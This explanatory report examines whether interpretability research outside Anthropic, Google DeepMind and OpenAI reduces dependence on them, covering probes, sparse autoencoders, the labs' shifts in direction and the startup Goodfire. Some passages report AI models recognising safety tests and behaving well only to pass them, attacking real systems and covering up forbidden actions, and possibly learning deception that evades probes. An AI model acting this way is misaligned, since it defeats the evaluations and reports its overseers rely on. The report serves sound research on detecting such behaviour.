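# Interpretability research outside the frontier AI labs, and whether it makes the field less dependent on them

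## How interpretability research can depend on a few AI companies

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Developers make language models such as ChatGPT through training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on a very large body of text. Interpretability is needed because no programmer writes the rules by which the model answers a question, and nothing in the finished model shows what any of those numbers is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the numbers which parts of a model carry which information, and what steps the model takes to turn a question into an answer. Good methods would let a developer or an outside inspector check a model for deception, for example, without relying on what the model writes about itself. In October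 2026, the newsletter Hyperdimensional described that goal as still very far off.

A few companies play a large part in interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) described the field as strongly influenced by research teams in the private sector. Its author list included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as researchers from universities and smaller organisations such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the main frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In this report, an independent institution is an organisation that does or supports interpretability research and that no frontier lab owns or runs. It may still rely on a lab's money or models.

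### What researchers do and what they need

A language model is a network of many simple units called neurons. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in training that set how strongly one neuron affects another, and they stay the same between prompts. Its activations are the values it computes for each prompt. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compared the daily work to biology on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*. Ameisen's team looks at which parts of a model are active in different contexts, guesses what one part does, then switches it off to see whether the behaviour stops. Observing parts and switching them off both require access to the inside of the model, which people who use it only through a chat window don't have.

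A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept or behaviour. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher feeds in texts about cats and averages the activations to get a "cat direction" of (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, the researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number and adds up the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) give a score of 0.70, while activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0) give 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first text. Real probes use thousands of neurons and usually learn their numbers from labelled examples. They can miss cases unlike those examples. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy passed 90% on the best models and was no better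 than chance on the smallest.

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of looking for concepts without that choice. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, each of which researchers hope to understand. The method suits a model in which one neuron serves several concepts. Suppose, as in another example from Astral Codex Ten, that neurons 1 and 2 fire together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". Activations of (2, 1, 1) look like a jumble, but they are the cat pattern (1, 1, 0) plus the chair pattern (1, 0, 1), with no bread. An SAE that had learned the three patterns could recover that answer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a common training objective, which is to minimise the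 average of

‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z).

Here h stands for the activations, D for the list of patterns, z for how strongly each pattern is present, and b for a constant offset. The squared term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, Ω(z) penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Researchers disagree about how much SAEs achieve. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and warned that a feature can be readable, or useful for control, without being part of the computation the model performs. They also describe a test of steering a Llama model towards a chosen output language, in which a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two acted on different layers, so the gap is not all due to the SAE. Even the premise that neurons mix concepts is disputed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks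 Are 'Already Clean'*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main job, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this did not significantly change the big picture. With so much unsettled, a lab will sometimes have good scientific reasons to drop a method, and outside groups that have built on it then have to decide whether to drop it too.

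The computing power a project needs depends heavily on the method and the size of the model. Probes need little because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best performed about as well as a full language model acting as monitor, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A student could also train a small SAE. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports training one on a Llama model with about a billion parameters in just under eight hours on a single graphics processor. Covering a whole family of larger models takes far more computing power. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning that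 anyone may download and examine their weights. Producing the tools required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Outside researchers can now use the tools without repeating that work, but only on the models that Google DeepMind chose to cover.

The work also needs people who can both program and run experiments, and they are expensive. Anthropic's January 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, offered $315,000 to $560,000 a year. By June the range for the post was $350,000 to $850,000. Goodfire has listed a research post at $200,000 to $400,000. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* put median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the subject. Computer scientists may earn more, but a university would still struggle to match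 a lab's offer.

Several kinds of institution do or support interpretability research outside the labs.

| Kind of institution | Example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Goodfire | Researches interpretability as a business |
| Nonprofit | EleutherAI | Releases open models, training data and tools, and studies how models learn |
| University group | David Bau's group at Northeastern University | Publishes research and trains doctoral students |
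| Shared infrastructure | National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | Runs large open-weight models that researchers elsewhere can examine remotely |
| Training programme | MATS | Pairs new researchers with experienced mentors |

### Four channels of dependence

A frontier lab can affect work outside its walls through money, models, people and the choice of research questions.

Interpretability research depends on AI companies most directly for money. A lab pays its own researchers, so its managers can end a project by moving the budget. It may also give outside groups grants, contracts or free computing time, and it can withdraw that support just as quickly. Public money is an alternative, but the sums are small compared with what the companies spend. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts American federal support for non-defence academic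 AI research at $1.5 billion, as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. Those figures cover AI research of every kind and don't show how much of either sum went to interpretability.

Dependence on models is harder to escape, because even a well-funded group needs models to study. Industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to the same paper. Konwinski (2026) complains in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities essentially cannot get access to the most advanced systems. Kramár and colleagues could train probes on Gemini because their employer owns it. Outsiders usually work on open-weight models. Boxo and colleagues used Llama and Qwen, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Apollo Research trained deception probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Llama and Qwen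 come from Meta and Alibaba, which are not among the three main frontier labs, so outsiders partly depend on other companies. If a company stopped publishing weights, the effect would be gradual, because it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. Outside research would continue on models that grew older each year.

People move between the labs and other institutions, mostly for pay and access. A nonprofit or university may spend years training a researcher whom a lab then hires. Hashim, writing about economists and philosophers who had recently joined Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suggested that outside experts may be drawn even more by access to the newest systems than by money. This is probably even more true of interpretability researchers, who study the inside of those systems. Researchers also leave the labs for independent institutions, which then gain skills that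 a lab paid to develop. Cammarata, for example, worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire.

The labs can influence which questions outside researchers choose without paying them or signing contracts with them, because students read widely cited papers and extend them with whatever tools are available. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced 795 papers and the companies 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. This is a rough measure of influence, since the count includes much besides interpretability and a citation may express disagreement. Still, it suggests that a few labs could set most of a field's agenda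 even if outside researchers write most of its papers.

### Exposure, and a simple way to calculate it

Exposure is how much of the field's work would stop or change direction if frontier labs changed their priorities. A small model shows what it depends on. Let L be the share of all interpretability work that the labs do, and suppose they cut that work by a fraction c. The labs then drop an amount cL. Outside institutions hire the people or take up the projects behind a fraction a of it, which leaves a loss of cL(1 − a). Meanwhile a fraction d of the outside work, which makes up 1 − L of the field, depends on the labs and shrinks in the same proportion as theirs. That adds a further loss of cd(1 − L). Altogether:

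Loss = c[L(1 − a) + d(1 − L)]

Suppose the labs do half the field's work and cut their work by 40%, so that L = 0.5 and c = 0.4. If no outside work depends on the labs and outside institutions take on none of the work the labs drop, the field loses 0.4 × 0.5, or 20% of its work. If half the outside work depends on the labs, the loss rises to 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.25), or 30%. If outside institutions also take on half of the work the labs drop, the loss falls back to 20%. The table adds two cases with the same 40% cut but a smaller lab share.

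| Labs' share of the work (L) | Outside work that depends on labs (d) | Dropped work taken up outside (a) | Loss to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 25% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If outside work does not depend on the labs, halving the labs' share halves the loss, from 20% to 10%. If half of the outside work depends on them, the same change reduces the loss only from 30% to 25%. New institutions therefore reduce exposure much less if they depend on the labs' money or follow the labs' plans. Rehiring makes up for that dependence only when aL is at least as large as d(1 − L).

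The formula simplifies by treating all work as equally valuable and all rehiring as immediate. A researcher who leaves a lab for a university also loses access to the lab's unreleased models, so work that the formula counts as rescued may continue in a reduced form. The formula also uses a single number, d, where several are needed, because a group may receive no money from the labs but rely entirely on their models.

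### Events that would test an institution

Whether an institution is independent in practice depends on what might go wrong. Five events cover most of the possibilities:

- A lab cuts its interpretability team. The institution needs secure funding of its own, and it reduces the field's loss further if it can hire some of the people who leave.
- A lab changes its methods, as Google DeepMind has done. An outside group may have built its work on the lab's tools, or have funders who follow the lab's lead.
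- Companies stop releasing open-weight models. Groups that cannot train their own models would have to rely on older ones or negotiate access to closed ones.
- A lab buys an independent group or hires away its staff. The research may well continue, but the labs' share of the field grows and the next cut does more damage.
- Investment in AI falls everywhere. Labs would be making cuts just when startups could not raise the money to hire anyone, so a would fall as c rose.

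An institution can pass one of these tests and fail another. A university group with a public grant might be barely affected by layoffs at a lab, yet have no new models to study if open-weight releases ended. A startup with cash reserves could benefit from the same layoffs but go out of business in a general downturn.

### Four views of the problem

People who accept that the field is exposed to a few companies' decisions draw different conclusions. Some think the labs should lead anyway, because they have the models, computing power and large teams. Anthropic predicts in a job advertisement that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science". On this view, better research justifies some exposure.

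Others hope independent companies will keep the research going when a lab loses interest, because these companies can earn money from interpretability. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive Eric Ho, presents independent research across several labs and kinds of model as a way to speed up progress.

Advocates of nonprofit and public research doubt that any company should decide what gets studied. EleutherAI, which has 15 full- and part-time staff, says that decisions about AI should not be left to employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, executive director Biderman asked the United States Senate for more funding for open AI research and warned against a trend towards secrecy and privatisation.

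Sceptics answer that all these institutions are independent largely in name, because they draw on the same pool of money, study models that companies choose to release, and train people whom the labs later hire. In the formula, they believe d is close to 1 and a is close to 0. If they are right, the field's loss is close to c whatever share of the work the labs do, and founding more institutions of the same kind would barely change it.

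## The case for doing the work inside frontier labs, and the record of changed priorities

The main argument for doing interpretability research inside frontier labs is that the newest models are there. Lab researchers can examine a model before the company releases it, compare it with copies saved earlier in training, and ask colleagues to change it if they find something wrong. Outsiders usually have to wait for a finished open-weight model. By then the developer has made most of the decisions that outsiders' findings could have influenced.

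### What researchers can do inside a lab

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 shows how much early access can matter. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful conduct its developers did not intend, was 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a way to suppress that recognition.

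The researchers used a simple method, which Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). They recorded activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and subtracted the activations for one like "you are talking to a real user". In an imaginary model of three neurons, if the test prompt gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the other gives (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), the difference is (0.6, 0, −0.1). This difference is called a steering vector. Subtracting it from the activations while the model runs makes the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. When the researchers did this, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The true rate could be different, since the subtraction solved only part of the problem and may have had side effects, but Anthropic learned before release that it could not rely on the 0%.

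No outsider could have run this test at the time, because it required the activations of an unreleased model. One pair of prompts was otherwise enough, and SAEs did no better. The case is therefore strong evidence that access is valuable, but weak evidence that interpretability needs the labs' large teams and computing budgets. Outsiders could do similar work if a lab gave them access. OpenAI has announced that it will allow some embedded evaluators, as TheZvi notes in *AI #197*.

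Anthropic has since used more elaborate tools in its audits, including a natural language autoencoder. One part of it describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's descriptions included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected the model recognizing a test at rates above 5%, while the model's written reasoning rarely mentioned it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective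 Altruism Forum, warns that the tool can describe thoughts the model never had. Its descriptions are better treated as leads for investigators than as proof of what a model computed.

Labs also hold records that help explain how a model came to behave as it does. Nanda's team has looked through transcripts of Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies that publish a model's weights don't usually publish such transcripts.

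Frontier labs pay more, and their researchers do not have to spend time applying for grants. Their salaries are secure, but the employer can move them from interpretability to other work.

### What Amodei asked of outsiders

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers cannot rule out deception by questioning a model, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would find most kinds of problem, and he expected interpretability to get there within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

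Computing power seemed important to this plan. Anthropic had used SAEs to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, these features covered at most 3% of the concepts, and larger models would need far more work.

Yet Amodei also wanted interpretability work done outside the labs. He called the field a natural fit for academics and independent researchers, because it resembles basic science and many parts of it do not need huge computing resources. He wanted many more of them to work on it, and particularly encouraged neuroscientists, who can collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from brains. He said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and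 told them that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that need explanations for decisions. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China, which he thought would give interpretability more time.

He did not ask labs to give outsiders access to unreleased models. Under this plan, outsiders would contribute mostly basic science, and companies would inspect their own products.

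A footnote in the same essay gives a reason to doubt that division of labour. Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the questions that a developer keeps out of training to measure what a model has learned. If a developer trains a model until a deception probe stops flagging it, the model may only have learned to deceive in a way that the probe misses. Amodei therefore advised developers to be very hesitant about training on interpretability findings, and to avoid consulting them too often during one training run. An outside inspector would find that rule easier to follow than a lab that both trains and inspects a model while under pressure to release it.

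### The labs' teams in 2026

None of the three main labs appears to publish the size of its interpretability team. Google DeepMind's December 2025 statement of strategy has eight authors, which gives a rough minimum for the size of its team.

Anthropic's interpretability team does research and also inspects models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team has helped investigate several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, and it supervises people on Anthropic's fellowship programme. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports a fellow's improvement to the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The code and a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model are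 public, so outsiders can use the improved version.

OpenAI's interpretability work is the hardest to judge. In 2025, Amodei credited the company with "some interpretability efforts". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff struggled to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, and its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI may have had too few interpretability researchers to explain the breaches itself, though it may have had other reasons for considering an acquisition.

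### Business pressure at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Interpretability was part of the team's plan. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote at the time, as quoted by The Next Web, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This is one side's account of a dispute, but Leike was criticizing the company's priorities and did not say that the research had failed. Outsiders could see from the episode that even a public promise of a fixed share of resources might last less than a year.

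Later reorganisations at OpenAI are weaker evidence about interpretability than they might seem, because neither of the teams involved was an interpretability group. The company closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and The Next Web calls that team Superalignment's successor. But according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its job was to promote the company's stated mission, and its seven employees moved to other teams. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team shortly before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI denied disbanding it.

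The Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) gives better evidence of business pressure. Drawing on ten current and former employees, Criddle reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT as competition increased. It isn't clear whether interpretability researchers lost resources. Still, long-term research in such a company has to compete with the main product, and a new rival can change how the company divides its resources even when there is no new scientific result.

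### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's change of direction began with an experiment. In an earlier progress update, the company had described its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Nanda later said that the team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and that he learned little in the first half of the year. The team kept trying to rebuild activations more accurately from a few features, without knowing whether greater accuracy would make SAEs more useful. It then decided to try SAEs on a practical task and compare them with simpler methods.

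Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants something harmful. The researchers expected a probe that relied on a few SAE features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. An ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, might learn such patterns and then fail on prompts that lacked them.

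The researchers took harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. To harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusal to help. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked dangerous, for example ones that asked only how many words a harmful request contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on another 1,014. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The activations came from a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model.

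The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and check prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, a probe did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

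The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Other familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on held-out familiar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar prompts but did matter for unfamiliar ones.

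SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such clues, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran parallel tests for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws. Two of the Google DeepMind researchers co-authored that paper, so the two studies were not fully independent. In tests of deception detection, Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes.

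Smith and colleagues said their probing result alone would not have changed the team's plans. But other researchers had found SAEs disappointing for steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the few successes involved rather artificial tasks. The team therefore cut back its basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, though it did not call them useless.

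Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that handled unfamiliar prompts better. Marks said the experiment tested whether a classifier does better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts, and that a negative answer would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is something people want done, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks is probably right that the probing test alone could not settle whether SAEs find real concepts. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data, even though they accounted for 71% of its variation.

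### A turn towards nearer-term work

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of what it called pragmatic interpretability. In the team's view, a project should normally have a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards a larger goal. For example, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested is a proxy for doing the same to more capable models later. Researchers should also try simple methods, such as prompting and probes, before inventing complicated ones. They may follow their curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

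Some of the team's stated reasons concerned the research itself: progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed the team, SAEs still made large errors when they rebuilt activations, and most existing methods struggled with large models that used tools and reasoned at length. But the team also relied partly on a forecast that experiments on SAEs cannot test. It thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive within two to five years, and it particularly valued research that would be useful by then.

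Anthropic took a similar course over the following year. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had historically aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully, by splitting them into understandable parts. It now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey gave several reasons:

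- Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies increasingly need to find out why.
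- Developers need to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in future.

These are safety reasons, based on evidence about the models rather than evidence that a method has failed. The same work also helps Anthropic release models and explain incidents to customers, so safety and business motives are hard to separate here. The change does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has abandoned Amodei's goal for 2027, because a lab might detect most problems in a model without fully understanding how it works.

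### Whether good science answers the objection

Defenders of the labs can reply that scientists should be willing to drop a method after testing it, which is a good defence of Google DeepMind's March 2025 decision. The company published its numbers, including those that complicated its conclusion, and researchers elsewhere had similar results. An independent group might have been slower to stop, especially if a grant or product depended on SAEs.

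The defence is weaker for the broader change in December 2025. Experiments can show that a linear probe beats an SAE at a task, but how long a field should wait for results depends on what researchers want and when they expect AGI. Google DeepMind acknowledged that someone confident that AGI is far off would not share all of its urgency, and that parts of its approach would matter less to someone who mainly wanted scientific understanding. It also said it could not rule out that more ambitious work would succeed, given time and investment.

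*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach favors projects that raise a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better, because looking inside a model takes extra effort and the results have to compete with methods that skip it. Other critics add that great scientific discoveries often came from curiosity, and that nobody could have said in advance what they would be useful for. Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one such exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Such tests work well for methods that are nearly ready to use, but a promising idea at an early stage might fail them for years, and the pragmatic approach does little to protect it.

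A decision that is sensible for one team can be bad for the field if every team makes it. Suppose ten teams work on a difficult method, and each has an independent 5% chance of making it succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one team leaves, the chance falls only to 37%, but if all ten leave for the same good reason, it falls to zero. Google DeepMind called ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and did not want everyone to stop, but it called on more researchers in industry and academia to join its own approach. If they do, the ambitious work will need other funders.

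### One method or the whole field

Interpretability as a whole has kept going. In 2025, the podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, though Nanda now thought its most ambitious vision was probably dead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a slump in 2024 and 2025, when different teams' maps of the same model disagreed and features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague. By September 2026, researchers had stopped looking for a single technique that would explain everything, and the field was becoming exciting again.

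SAEs also survived the labs' declining interest in them. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope 2 tools months after it had cut back its SAE research, and Anthropic researchers were still developing a new variety of SAE in June 2026 (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The goal of understanding a whole model has suffered more, because two of the main labs turned away from it within about a year.

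Independent researchers have continued to pursue that goal. At Goodfire, for example, Cammarata argued that neurons have one main job, and gave a preliminary estimate that this holds for about 90% of the neuron directions in one Qwen model. TheZvi reports in *I Can See Everything* that some OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability were very enthusiastic about the result, and that specialists were less so. It may prove less important than the enthusiasts hope, but a field in which every team worked to an 18-month horizon might not have produced it.

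The direct effect of Google DeepMind's decisions on the field was probably small. If the field had 300 people in 2025, which is one reading of Wiblin's "hundreds", the eight named authors would have made up less than 3% of it. A larger effect would have to come through the exposure formula's d, the share of outside work that follows the labs. Students and funders may have given up SAEs because a well-known team did, or because they read the same evidence and agreed with it. Nobody appears to have measured how many did so for each reason.

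## The case for independent companies: Goodfire

A company that earned income from interpretability could keep working on a method after the labs had dropped it. People who favour this route argue that investors can put far more money into one group than philanthropists usually do, and that a company with many customers does not have to follow any one customer's plans. The main example is Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies, calls the leading company in interpretability research. Guide Labs and Leap Labs have also treated interpretability as a business, but neither appears to have raised a comparable amount.

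Yan-David Erlich of B Capital, an investment firm that backs Goodfire, has made the commercial case. He used to help run Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking AI experiments. In Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026; the actual sum was $150 million), Erlich recalled thousands of teams that could monitor their models but "couldn't truly understand why their models behaved the way they did". If even a small share of those teams would pay for an explanation, interpretability has a market outside the frontier labs. The article also describes Goodfire as one of the "neolabs", companies researching ideas that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have neglected. Such a company may even benefit when a frontier lab drops a subject, because it has less competition and more people to hire.

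Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026. If a researcher costs $600,000 a year, including computing, that would pay for 50 researchers for five years, whereas EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff. In the exposure formula, a company with that much money could raise a, the share of dropped work that outside institutions take up. But investors want a profit, which they usually get when a larger company buys the startup or when the startup lists its shares on a stock market. A frontier lab is an obvious buyer, so the money that keeps a startup independent for a few years can lead to a lab owning it later.

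### Founders, products and customers

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho, the chief executive, had started RippleMatch, a recruiting company where Balsam was the founding engineer. McGrath, the chief scientist, came from DeepMind and, according to Goodfire, had founded the mechanistic interpretability team there.

Only one of the three founders came from a frontier lab, but the company soon hired others who had worked at one. Goodfire said in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that its team included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its researchers had written three of the most-cited papers in the field. It has also recruited from smaller organisations, including Lee Sharkey from Apollo Research. Goodfire gained skills that other institutions had paid to develop. It also gave lab researchers another place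 to work if they wanted to stay in interpretability, a field that previously had few such employers.

Goodfire launched its first main product, Ember, in December 2024. Contrary Research describes Ember as an online service that lets customers change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal features directly. Goodfire now sells Silico, a set of tools for finding out why a model behaves as it does and for correcting it. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, Silico includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. Verdantix, a research firm, reports that individual researchers can download the software for a Mac, that companies can install a version on their own systems, and that Goodfire also does some consulting. The company version matters commercially because customers can examine a secret model without sending the weights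 to anyone else.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. The company also works with Prima Mente, whose model of chemical marks on DNA led Goodfire to a possible new way of detecting Alzheimer's disease. Several of these partners build or use specialised scientific models. They want to learn what a model has discovered and check that its predictions rest on real biology rather than an accident in the data. None of the partners named in the announcement is a frontier lab, which supports the claim that interpretability has other buyers.

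It is harder to tell whether those buyers pay Goodfire enough to sustain it. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced Balsam and McGrath as having landed a first wave of blue-chip customers, a couple of whom had found Goodfire through the founders' earlier appearance on the show. Goodfire does not appear to publish its revenue or say how much comes from each customer. It says that it works "deeply and selectively" with partners, which suggests a few large contracts. If so, it could depend heavily on a single client, as a charity can on a single donor.

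### Who has invested

Goodfire has announced three rounds of funding, worth $207 million in total.

| Date | Amount | Known link to a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | Part came from a fund that Menlo Ventures leads jointly with Anthropic |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Anthropic invested directly, reportedly $1 million |
| February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | The announcement does not name Anthropic among the investors |

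The $1 million figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. If it is right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the April 2025 round and less than half a per cent of everything Goodfire has raised. Goodfire could easily have replaced that money, and Anthropic's public support may have been worth more. The investment was Anthropic's first direct one in another company, and Dario Amodei said at the time that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Other investors may have taken this support as a sign that the technology was sound.

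Goodfire also has a less direct link to Anthropic through Menlo Ventures. In Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, a Menlo partner described joining Goodfire's board. Menlo therefore had a say in Goodfire's decisions while it ran a fund with Anthropic. This does not show that Anthropic influenced Goodfire's research. The larger financial risk is probably a fall in investment across AI, since nearly all of Goodfire's money has come from venture capital.

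### Using interpretability during training

On the day it announced the $150 million, Goodfire published McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which started a dispute about whether the company might make AI less safe. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wanted to use interpretability to see what a model was about to learn from each example, and then choose which parts it should learn. Goodfire calls this intentional design.

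McGrath's example is a set of texts that solve maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at maths, but it also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, a researcher can give each SAE feature a score,

score = average over the text of z(d · g),

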